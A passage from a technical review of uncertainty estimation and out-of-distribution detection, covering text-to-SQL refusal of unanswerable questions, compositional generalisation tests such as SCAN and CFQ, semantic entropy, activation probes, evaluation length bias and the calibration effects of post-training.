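| Publications | 63.1 | 90.8 | 97.8 | 51.1 | 66.8 |
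| Recipes | 65.1 | 50.5 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 55.4 |
| Restaurants | 73.0 | 84.0 | 94.1 | 62.6 | 76.4 |
| Social | 57.3 | 81.3 | 54.5 | 35.5 | 34.5 |

The parser's own confidence was a poor way to detect unsupported requests in all eight subjects. Weighting surprising words worked best in five, and a convolutional network trained to predict which properties a question needs worked best in the other three. Weighting surprising words was close to guessing on the social questions, where the parser could handle questions about the start of a job or the end of a degree, but not the end of a job or the start of a degree. The supported and unsupported questions use the same words, so no word is surprising.

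A perfect detector would have raised accuracy by 20 points in every subject. The surprise method raised it by 6 to 16 points in five subjects and lowered it slightly in three, including recipes, even though it had the highest AUROC of any detector there. A false alarm lowers accuracy only if the parser would have got the question right, and on recipes too many of the false alarms fell on such questions.

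### Questions a database cannot answer

A large language model that writes SQL usually receives the question along with the database's schema, which lists its tables and columns. The model is therefore given the limits of what it can express, whereas Ferguson and colleagues' detector had to infer them from examples. Unanswerable questions are common in practice. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a commercial product in which 20% of users' questions were problematic.

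Saxer and colleagues had GPT-4o generate questions that a database of cancer biomarkers could not answer. They reviewed these, kept ten of each of eight kinds, and gave the 80 questions to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. With only a set of rules about when to refuse, the model recognised 37% as unanswerable. Adding worked examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions raised this to about 80%. The model then recognised nearly every question about a missing column, such as a protein's 3D structure, but only half of those about missing values, such as genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues", because a schema lists columns and not their contents. When several columns could have answered a question, it recognised the ambiguity 30% of the time at best. The unanswerable examples in each prompt were those most similar to the question being tested, drawn from the same set of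 80, so these figures probably overstate how well the method would work on a new kind of question.

Much newer models still fail to recognise most such questions unless the prompt warns about them. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced flaws into 1,800 questions from Spider and BIRD and tested 16 models on the flawed and original versions. The models always had the option of returning no SQL. The table gives the averages for three prompts.

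| What the prompt told the model | Flaws detected, % | Original questions given a query, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about flaws | 31.9 | 98.8 |
| The question may contain errors | 67.2 | 90.3 |
| The question is flawed | 93.1 | 52.3 |

With the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, detecting 49.2% of the flaws. GPT-6.1 Sol detected 41.7%, up from 26.1% for the older GPT-5.4. Detection looked excellent with the last prompt, but mostly because the models' answers followed what the prompt stated. The largest Qwen3.5 model detected 96.8% of the flaws but also refused to write a query for 99.6% of the original questions. Some original questions are vague, as Liu and colleagues found on Spider, so a few refusals may have been reasonable.

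Detection depended as much on the kind of flaw as on the prompt. When the prompt said that the question might contain errors, the models detected 97.2% of contradictions within a question and 90.0% of requests that SQL cannot express. They detected only 58.6% of cases where the schema lacked a necessary table or column, the flaw most like the seat change, and 24.2% of ambiguous questions. In most of the failures that Lin and colleagues analysed, the model had added an assumption without flagging it, such as treating "person" as "actor".

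Contradictions are much harder to detect when they are in the data. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on analysing spreadsheets and other tables that had necessary information deleted or conflicting values inserted. A refusal for the right reason earned one point, and a warning followed by a speculative answer earned half a point. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 24.2% of the possible points, and models rarely detected the conflicts.

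A developer can train a detector on a model's internal activations instead of relying on its reply. *LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this for two 8-billion-parameter models, so that the system could refuse a request before writing any SQL. The detector's average F1 score across four datasets, one of them a reading test without SQL, was 88.5% for one model and 88.8% for the other. Asking DeepSeek's chat model directly scored 83.2%. Semantic entropy scored about 70%, but this may underrate the method because the test compared sampled queries by their syntax.

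These F1 scores make weak detectors look better than they are. The published accuracy, precision and recall for one dataset, TriageSQL, imply that about half of its test questions were unanswerable. A detector that flagged every question would therefore have scored an F1 of about 67%, the same as semantic entropy. On TriageSQL, the trained detector caught 99.8% of the unanswerable questions, but 23% of the questions it flagged were answerable. It also needs new labelled examples for each new domain.

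### New combinations of familiar parts

Researchers study new combinations mostly with artificial datasets, because these let them control exactly what a parser has seen. SCAN contains navigation commands and the actions they stand for. For example, "turn left twice and jump" becomes `LTURN LTURN JUMP`. Its standard tests withhold particular combinations:

- **New uses of "jump".** Training includes "jump" by itself and commands such as "run twice". The test includes "jump twice".
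- **New uses of "turn left".** The test combines "turn left" with words that training paired only with other commands.
- **Longer outputs.** The test requires longer sequences of actions than any in training.

CFQ is larger and closer to ordinary language. It pairs questions with SPARQL queries that search the Freebase database. One question is "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?", where the codes stand for names. Its query needs four conditions, because each of the two people must have directed each of the two films.

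Hand-picked tests may not represent compositional shift in general. Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, found that a model's rank varied a lot from one SCAN test to another. Maximum compound divergence is a more systematic way to divide a dataset into training and test sets. It treats the rules that generate each example as atoms and combinations of rules as compounds. The split keeps the atoms about equally common in both sets while making the compounds differ as much as possible. In a very small example, the training set might contain "jump twice" and "run thrice", and the test set "jump thrice" and "run twice". The two sets use the same words equally often but have no commands in common.

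### Detecting a new combination

Lukovnikov, Däubener and Fischer (2021), in *Detecting Compositionally Out-of-Distribution Examples in Semantic Parsing*, tested whether a parser's uncertainty reveals such examples. They trained Transformers and gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. They took familiar test examples from a random tenth of the training data that they withheld from the parser.

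The study's two main scores were the average entropy of the predictions at each step and the negative log-likelihood of the whole sequence, summed without correcting for length. The study also averaged predictions over five dropout runs, five models with the same architecture, or three Transformers and three GRU networks. Both scores therefore measure total uncertainty, and the study did not test disagreement between models. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

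| Test set | Transformer, entropy | Transformer, summed | GRU, entropy | GRU, summed | Five Transformers, entropy | Mixed ensemble, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New uses of "jump" | 99.5 | 99.5 | 89.9 | 85.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
| New uses of "turn left" | 86.7 | 82.5 | 84.5 | 81.6 | 98.5 | 97.1 |
| Longer outputs | 79.8 | 88.4 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 93.0 | 97.3 |
| SCAN, maximum divergence | 88.1 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 96.8 | 99.5 |
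| CFQ, maximum divergence | 92.9 | 91.5 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 95.9 | 96.7 |

The Transformer detected new uses of "jump" almost perfectly, perhaps because the word appeared in training only as a complete one-word command. To check whether the model was reacting only to the word's position, Lukovnikov and colleagues added training examples with "jump" in other positions. At the threshold that caught 90% of the new uses, the Transformer then wrongly flagged 4.6% of familiar commands, up from 1.4%. The GRU network still did much worse, at 38.9%.

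The Transformer did badly on longer outputs, at both parsing and detection. It tended to stop too early, so its summed score included fewer uncertain steps. A different way of encoding word positions raised its AUROC for entropy from 79.8% to 86.0%, still below the GRU network's 93.6%. Output length helps the summed score on this test, but it can't explain the GRU network's lead on average entropy.

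Dropout improved most results but made detection of longer outputs worse, with the GRU network's summed score falling from 97.7% to 93.0%. Ensembles were more dependable. Mixing the two architectures helped most on SCAN's maximum-divergence test. On CFQ, the mixed ensemble scored 96.7% and an ensemble of five GRU networks scored 96.3%, a difference too small to mean much with only one or two training runs per split. The mixed ensemble did well on every test, so a developer could use it without knowing in advance which kind of shift to expect.

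### Unfamiliar or wrong?

These detection results are much better than those for translation, but they do not show what the scores detected. Both parsers were right on nearly all the familiar examples. Their accuracy on the unfamiliar ones, in per cent, was as follows:

| Test set | Transformer | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| New uses of "jump" | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| New uses of "turn left" | 90.0 | 62.8 |
| Longer outputs | 0.0 | 12.1 |
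| SCAN, maximum divergence | 1.7 | 20.9 |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 17.0 | 9.4 |

On most of these tests, the unfamiliar inputs are nearly the same set as the inputs the parser gets wrong. The "jump" test, for example, has about 7,700 unfamiliar commands, and the Transformer got about 30 of them right. An excellent error detector would therefore also look like an excellent OOD detector, even if it had no information about which combinations were new.

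"Turn left" is the exception. An ensemble of five Transformers separated the new uses from familiar commands with an AUROC of 98.5%, although a single Transformer parsed 90% of the new uses correctly. The scores therefore rise for new combinations even when the output is right, which makes them useful for OOD detection but poorly suited to blocking errors. If the ensemble was as accurate as the single model, about 120 of the roughly 1,200 new uses would be parsed incorrectly. A threshold that flagged 90% of the new uses would flag about 1,080 commands, of which at least 960 would have correct outputs. Lukovnikov and colleagues did not report whether the wrong outputs received higher scores than the right ones.

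Like the Transformer on "turn left", pretrained parsers often produce correct programs that were absent from their training data. In *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022) fine-tuned four such parsers on many splits of five datasets, with no program shared between the training and test sets of a split. Average accuracy was 76 to 88% on three of the datasets, about 60% on artificially worded Overnight questions, and 24 to 28% on naturally worded ones. A perfect OOD detector would have flagged every test example in all five datasets, including those the parsers got right.

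The four parsers also tended to fail on the same examples, which suggests that the failures were mostly due to the examples and the training data. Bogin and colleagues found that a program is likely to be hard if it contains a small group of connected symbols that never occurred together in training, unless training contained a very similar group. With the best group size for each dataset, this rule predicted success with an AUROC of 78 to 93%, while program length predicted it little better than guessing. The rule explains errors, but as it stands it can't detect them in a deployed system, because it needs the correct program.

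### Do language models still fail on new combinations?

Pretraining on ordinary text had solved part of the problem by 2020. Furrer and colleagues compared versions of T5, a pretrained Transformer, on the same tests. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test set | Small T5 without pretraining | Small T5 | Largest T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New uses of "jump" | 1.4 | 84.1 | 98.3 |
| Longer outputs | 19.4 | 10.9 | 2.0 |
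| CFQ, maximum divergence | 21.4 | 28.0 | 40.9 |

Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives similar words similar representations, so the model can treat "jump" like "run". This would not help it produce sequences longer than those it was trained on.

Prompting made a larger difference. *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models* describes a 2022 experiment with OpenAI's code-davinci-002. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the model got 16% of SCAN right. When a prompt with only 14 labelled examples had it split each command into simpler ones and solve them in order, accuracy rose to at least 99% on every test, including longer outputs. This worked less well on CFQ, whose questions are harder to split. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) then set a new record on CFQ by splitting questions according to their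 grammar.

Models trained only on the task still perform worse. According to *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), Transformers trained directly on SCAN still fail on longer outputs and new templates. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many methods with near-perfect scores need extra training data or drastic architectural changes.

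So large language models with suitable prompts don't typically show the near-total failure that made Lukovnikov and colleagues' examples easy to detect. The 2022 results don't establish how often the models of 2026 fail on new combinations, and examples from SCAN and CFQ may be in the training data because both datasets have been public for years. But as a model handles more new combinations correctly, a detector that rejects unfamiliar combinations will reject more correct answers.

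## What carries over to large language models?

A large language model also produces text one token at a time, so its outputs have sequence log-probabilities and Malinin and Gales's formulas still apply. *LProp* (2026), a method for estimating uncertainty in language-model agents, takes three of its baselines from their work: the summed log-probability of an output, and the entropy of sampled outputs with and without length normalisation. The tasks have changed more than the formulas, because people ask these models open questions, where any wording of the right answer is correct.

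### Grouping answers by meaning

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) used Malinin and Gales's length-normalised sequence entropy as a baseline. They sampled answers from a single model instead of an ensemble, because training several large models independently usually takes too much compute. They also computed the entropy over meanings instead of wordings, and called this semantic entropy.

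Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.4), "It is Paris" (0.4) or "Lyon" (0.2). The entropy over the three strings is:

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.05 nats

The first two answers mean the same thing, so together they have a probability of 0.8. The entropy over meanings is:

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 nats

More than half of the original figure came from the choice between "Paris" and "It is Paris", which doesn't matter to the person asking. BLEU variance had the same weakness in translation, because it counted two good wordings as disagreement.

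To find the groups, the system samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. It tests both directions because "Paris, on the Seine" entails "Paris", but "Paris" does not entail "Paris, on the Seine". A much smaller network trained to recognise entailment runs these tests. The system compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, and fewer than 20 samples are often enough. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 outputs by hand, the network had correctly classified whether answers meant the same thing for 92.7% on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, which asks about a given passage.

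A sample rarely contains every possible answer, so the last step is only an estimate. Kuhn and colleagues' formula for a sample averages −ln p over the groups with equal weights, which would give 0.92 instead of 0.50 in the example. Other versions weight the groups by their probabilities, as *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) does after rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. A discrete version uses each group's share of the sampled answers, so eight answers of "Paris" and two of "Lyon" also give 0.50. This version works even if the model's provider hides the probabilities.

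On TriviaQA, with a 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy predicted whether an answer was right more accurately than ordinary entropy, the similarity of the sampled texts or the model's own judgement of its answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) later used semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

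Many wrong answers are systematic. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in every sample, which makes its semantic entropy zero. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that classifiers trained to predict semantic entropy failed to separate wrong answers from right ones, while classifiers trained on answers labeled right or wrong succeeded. The link between entropy and correctness was especially weak on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

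### Is plain probability still competitive?

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared 16 scores on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote 539 questions in three versions. One version has a single right answer. Another has several, any of which is accepted, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out information needed to answer, so the only right response is to ask for clarification.

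GPT-5 judged the answers. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), in per cent, averaged over the five models. Goloburda and colleagues stopped rejecting answers at 75%, so these figures are not directly comparable with PRRs from earlier studies.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
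| Sequence probability | 58.0 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 41.5 |
| The same, length-normalised | 55.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 37.2 |
| Entropy of sampled sequences | 58.7 | 42.5 | 43.9 | 42.6 |
| The same, length-normalised | 56.1 | 37.1 | 40.0 | 36.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 58.9 | 42.9 | 44.4 | 42.5 |
| Agreement between samples (Deg) | 55.5 | 39.4 | 37.2 | 33.6 |
| Semantic density | 64.4 | 39.2 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| Stated confidence | 61.1 | 26.2 | 42.2 | 31.9 |

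Sequence probability, which needs only one answer, was never more than 1.2 points behind semantic entropy. Grouping sampled sequences by meaning was almost no better than using their entropy alone, perhaps because there are few ways to reword a short answer. Semantic density, which combines probabilities with similarity of meaning, was clearly better on questions with one right answer but no better on the others.

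Length normalisation made the scores worse by 2 to 6 points, although it had helped greatly with meeting transcripts. Kuhn and colleagues offer a likely reason, which is that dividing by length assumes longer outputs are no more uncertain than short ones. But if the right answer is a name or a date, a long answer may itself suggest that the model doesn't know it.

Every score got worse when several answers were right. If a model is asked for a desert animal and divides its probability equally between "camel", "scorpion" and "lizard", its semantic entropy is 1.10 nats, more than twice the 0.50 in the Paris example. Yet all three answers are right, while the model in the Paris example is wrong one time in five. Grouping can't solve this because the answers differ in meaning.

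Ambiguous questions caused the opposite error. The models hardly ever asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered confidently, so both their probabilities and the agreement between samples made the answers look reliable.

The average for stated confidence covers large differences between models. On questions with one right answer, GPT-4.1 had a PRR of 85.5%, and the two smallest models each had about 43%. Asking a model for its confidence may therefore work much better with stronger models. However, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 come from the same developer, and any errors they share could make GPT-4.1's figure too high.

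*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). The models were versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The table gives some of the AUROCs for Qwen3, in per cent. Deg measures how similar the sampled answers are in meaning, and P(True) is the probability the model gives, when asked, that its answer is true.

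| Score | 4B, trivia, direct answer | 1.7B, trivia, direct answer | 1.7B, trivia, with reasoning | 1.7B, mathematics, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 84.7 | 67.6 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| Perplexity | 82.1 | 71.0 | 66.4 | 64.4 |
| Semantic entropy | 75.3 | 69.9 | 80.6 | 74.2 |
| Agreement between samples (Deg) | 75.7 | 69.9 | 84.4 | 88.4 |
| P(True) | 85.8 | 65.0 | 63.5 | 69.1 |
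| Stated confidence | 73.1 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 57.5 |

When the Qwen and Llama models answered directly, agreement scores ranked first over all tasks and measures, and sequence probability ranked second. Agreement had a clear advantage when the models wrote out their reasoning. The probability of a long solution depends on the wording of every step, and two equally good solutions can share hardly any sentences. Agreement between final answers is less sensitive to wording.

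Agreement did not help everywhere. On programming problems that the 4-billion-parameter model answered directly, sequence probability, semantic entropy and Deg all had AUROCs of 47 to 48%, no better than guessing, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 65.8%. For DeepSeek-V3, Deg reached only 57.3% on trivia. A stronger model may give the same answer every time whether or not it is right, so agreement would do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

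*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), which tested versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, also found that sequence probability was the best score on average for short answers among methods that need no labels. For long answers, all of these methods were close to chance.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) gives a theoretical argument for scoring only the most probable output. In an artificial task with outputs of two to four tokens, greedy search, which takes the most probable token at each step, found the most probable output in all but one setting. Estimates of the entropy became noisier as the vocabulary and the outputs grew. Real outputs are harder to search, and in Stahlberg and Byrne's translation tests, greedy search usually missed the most probable output.

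### Training a detector on the model's activations

Probes are a successor to the confidence models of speech recognition. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the model's answer is right. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) trained one probe on the hidden states and another on how widely the model's attention was spread. Both averaged an AUROC of about 87% when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. For Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA, the attention probe reached 87.9%. Other work had reported 82.8% for semantic entropy, but with a different experimental set-up.

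Probes often lose accuracy on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, tried to correct this by adding features that did not depend on the dataset, but the results were inconclusive. In some cases the probe gave the new features too little weight. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* found that probes on a model's middle layers were consistently more robust than probes on its last layer. Doubling or quadrupling the number of training examples improved results slightly on familiar data and less consistently on unfamiliar data.

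Richardson's trained detectors for text-to-SQL had the same weakness on new databases. A probe is therefore a good choice for a company that can label answers to its users' questions, but riskier for a general assistant.

### When answer length decides the winner

Most benchmarks are too large for people to mark every answer, so researchers use an automatic score to judge which answers are right. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". ROUGE-L, a common score, compares the longest sequence of words the two texts share with the length of each. The shared word makes up the whole reference but only a sixth of the answer, giving an F1 score of 0.29. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the answer counts as wrong.

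Sequence probability also tends to be lower for longer answers, so it is counted as detecting an error that never happened.

| Answer | Uncertainty score | Correct label | Label from a length-biased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.2 | Right | Right |
| Short | 0.5 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Long | 0.8 | Right | Wrong |
| Long | 0.9 | Wrong | Wrong |

With the correct labels, the wrong answer has higher uncertainty than the right one in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. The faulty label raises the AUROC to 100%, although the detector is no better.

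*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect by testing eight uncertainty scores on four models and four datasets, with seven ways of labelling the answers. The ranking of the scores changed with the labelling method. Counting the words or characters in an answer did about as well as real uncertainty scores when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when the labels came from a language model acting as judge.

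Four people also marked each of 450 answers, and language-model judges agreed with them best. ROUGE-L can avoid some of the bias if it measures only recall, the share of the reference that appears in the answer. But "Paris, Lyon or Marseille" would then get full marks when the reference is "Paris". Santilli and colleagues also prove that random labelling errors do less harm, because such errors pull every AUROC towards 50% without favouring one method over another.

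BLEU causes similar trouble. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) used a BLEU cut-off of 0.3 to decide whether answers were right. When GPT-4 reasoned before answering trivia questions, its average BLEU score fell from 0.72 to 0.05, largely because BLEU penalises wordy answers. The AUROC of its sequence likelihood fell from 78.9% to 57.2%. Since the labels changed along with the answers, the drop in AUROC can't show that reasoning made the likelihood less informative.

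Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias inflated the ranking of sequence probability in an earlier benchmark. Length bias is less likely to explain the near tie in Goloburda and colleagues' results, because those answers were judged by a language model and were similar in length across the three kinds of question.

### Repeated samples are not an ensemble

Few researchers can afford to train even one large language model, so most sample repeatedly from a single model. These samples contain less information than the votes of an ensemble, though they can look similar.

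Suppose two models predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for a choice between two answers, while a third predicts (0.5, 0.5). Samples drawn at random from the first two models would divide about evenly between the answers, and so would samples from the third. The samples wouldn't show whether the task is ambiguous or the models lack knowledge. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) therefore treats semantic entropy as a measure of data uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) likewise criticizes a single model's sequence likelihood for not distinguishing the two cases.

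An ensemble needs fewer computing resources if it keeps one large model fixed and trains only several small sets of additional weights, called LoRA adapters. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* uses an ensemble of five adapters as one of its baselines. This baseline averages the adapters' predictions for the first token and computes mutual information. The first token is enough for a multiple-choice answer such as "B" but not for a paragraph. The ensemble members also get nearly all their knowledge from the same model, so they are likely to share its mistakes.

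It is unclear whether ensemble disagreement would give large language models the advantage it gave translation systems on foreign text. Ou and colleagues list reverse mutual information in their survey of methods, but neither they nor Goloburda and colleagues tested an ensemble.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

The first stage of training teaches a language model to predict ordinary text. If "Paris" follows a certain passage 80% of the time, the model minimises its expected loss by giving "Paris" a probability of 0.8. Post-training turns this base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but applies it to example replies. Preference training teaches the model to favour replies that people preferred over ones they rejected, which doesn't directly reward an accurate probability of 0.8 over 0.99.

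*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated when answers were grouped by meaning. The version that also had direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training, was significantly miscalibrated. Base models became underconfident, however, when they reasoned through mathematics problems before answering.

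Post-training can also make a model more sensitive to how a user phrases a question, as *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found when it compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2. Sampling repeatedly from one phrasing may then understate the uncertainty, because a paraphrase might produce a different answer.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examined whether the chat format contributes to the problem. According to the summary in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), it found that models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The latter paper also blames the way developers measure progress. Most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting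 ignorance.

This harm can be avoided. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's token-level confidence as a reward, and reports better calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without a loss of accuracy.

Poorly calibrated probabilities can also still be useful for finding errors. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of a Qwen2.5 model on one set of questions from 53.9% to 1.6%. Its AUROC stayed at 61.7% because the correction changed the size of the scores but not their order. The models in Goloburda and colleagues' benchmark had all been post-trained, and their sequence probabilities still ranked errors moderately well. Without tests of the base versions, however, it is impossible to tell how much post-training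 had worsened that ranking.

### Hidden probabilities and long answers

Some providers reveal only part of a model's predictions. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, researchers could obtain the log-probabilities of the chosen token and the 20 most likely tokens at each position. These are enough to compute the sequence probability of an answer, but not the exact entropy over a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. When Ou and colleagues treated DeepSeek-V3 as a black box, they could run only 7 of the 16 methods they had used on direct answers from smaller models. Without any probabilities, a user has to rely on agreement between samples, the model's stated confidence or a separate model that checks the answer.

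Long answers raise a different difficulty because they can be partly right. If nine of the ten claims in a biography are correct, neither "right" nor "wrong" accurately describes the whole text. A single uncertainty score for the whole text has the same problem, which may help explain why such scores were close to chance in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*.

The usual remedy is to split the answer into claims and score each one. *SeSE* (2025) describes a procedure from Farquhar and colleagues' work on semantic entropy. For each claim, the system generates questions, samples several answers to each, and averages the semantic entropies across questions. Alternatively, it prompts the model to rate each claim, either while extracting the claims or after listing them all.

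Sampling ten answers to each of three questions per claim would require 300 extra answers for a response with ten claims. Scoring claims separately also misses omissions, as confidence scores for transcribed words did, because a claim that the model left out gets no score. A medical answer could contain only true statements and still omit an important warning.

### What counts as out-of-distribution?

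In earlier experiments, researchers knew the training set, so they could tell which inputs were unfamiliar. Xiao and colleagues could call Dutch unfamiliar because they had trained their system on German–English pairs. A modern language model has probably been trained on Dutch, Reddit comments, film subtitles, medical articles and the Koran, so most of the collections used as unfamiliar inputs in translation research would no longer be unfamiliar. Its developer may have disclosed too little about the training data for outsiders to check.

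*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that true OOD data are hard to define for large language models and begins with an artificial case. It uses a small model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors, and then adds one typo to each of a chosen share of the words. Changing that share precisely controls how unfamiliar the text is. This test would not work for a model trained on web text, which contains many typos already.

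The paper also treats different styles of language and jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) as OOD. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses the term for changes to a prompt's format. In one of its tasks, a familiar prompt quotes 10 to 64 words from a book and an OOD prompt quotes 128. A model's training data surely contain longer quotations, so the 128-word quotation is unfamiliar only compared with the shorter ones.

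Researchers can sometimes estimate how much a test overlaps with a model's training data. *OODBench* (2026) did this for models that process both images and text. It estimated with 95% confidence that for at least 90% of open-source models, no more than 5% of its main test collection overlapped with the training data. Such an estimate requires open training data or a reasonable substitute. Low overlap doesn't guarantee that a concept is new to a model, which may have learned about it from quite different examples.

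### Choosing a reference

A developer can avoid the problem by specifying the reference data against which inputs are compared. For an airline's assistant, the reference could be the fine-tuning examples or last month's requests. A question about lost luggage is then OOD if the reference contains nothing similar, even if the underlying model was trained on many discussions of luggage.

The relative Mahalanobis distance measured how far a sentence's internal states were from those of a translation system's training data. The same calculation could compare a new request with the airline's log, but it would require access to the model's activations, which many providers don't give. As in translation, a large distance wouldn't show that the answer was wrong. Ou and colleagues include this distance in their survey of methods but not in their experiments, so their benchmark doesn't test how well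 it works for general question answering.

*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* reports that AUROC was 15 to 22% lower on Natural Questions, which it treats as out-of-domain, than on its other datasets, but its own tables show a less consistent pattern. The next table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of sequence likelihood when the prompt included a few worked examples.

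| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Mistral v0.3, 7B | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 54.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.5 | 67.0 |

Only GPT-4o shows a clear fall, and the labels depend on BLEU. Natural Questions also draws its answers from Wikipedia, which was almost certainly in these models' training data. The questions are therefore poor evidence of how a model behaves on unfamiliar facts, though they may be harder or phrased differently.

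Events after a model's training cutoff seem like a better test, because they can't have been in its training data. Ou and colleagues give such events as an example of high knowledge uncertainty that can lead to confident mistakes, but they did not measure this, since all three of their datasets are years older than the models they tested. The cutoff is also an imperfect boundary, because some later events are easy to predict and some earlier facts are so obscure that the model never learned them. Questions about later events can also look familiar. If a country has elected a new president since the cutoff, a model asked "Who is the president?" may confidently name the previous one. An OOD detector that examined only the question would not flag it, because nothing about the question is unusual.

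### Has the concept lost its use?

There is a good argument for abandoning OOD detection in general assistants and measuring error detection directly, instead of using OOD as a substitute for it. Nobody outside the developer can tell which inputs are unfamiliar, and users care whether the answer is right. A broadly trained model can answer many new questions correctly and still repeat errors on familiar ones, so rejecting unfamiliar questions would remove good answers without catching confident misconceptions.

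*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) argues that distribution shift still matters because large models can get abruptly worse on very different languages or specialised jargon. Part of its evidence comes from WILDS, a benchmark in which models trained on one domain were less accurate on others. These results are weak evidence about a model trained on almost every domain. But even a very large training set contains far more text in some languages and subjects than in others, so the claim is plausible for the rarer ones.

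A better argument for keeping the concept is that the detector may become unreliable on new kinds of questions even when the language model does not. A company chooses a threshold using labelled questions, and the threshold's error rate holds only while new questions resemble those. The same applies to a trained probe or a calibration temperature. If an airline starts selling hotel rooms, its assistant may answer hotel questions well, but the airline has no measured error rate for them. If it detects the change, it can label some hotel answers before relying on the old threshold.

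OOD detection against a stated reference can show that past tests no longer cover what users are asking. This is a narrower task than deciding whether to trust an answer, and it doesn't require knowing the language model's training data.
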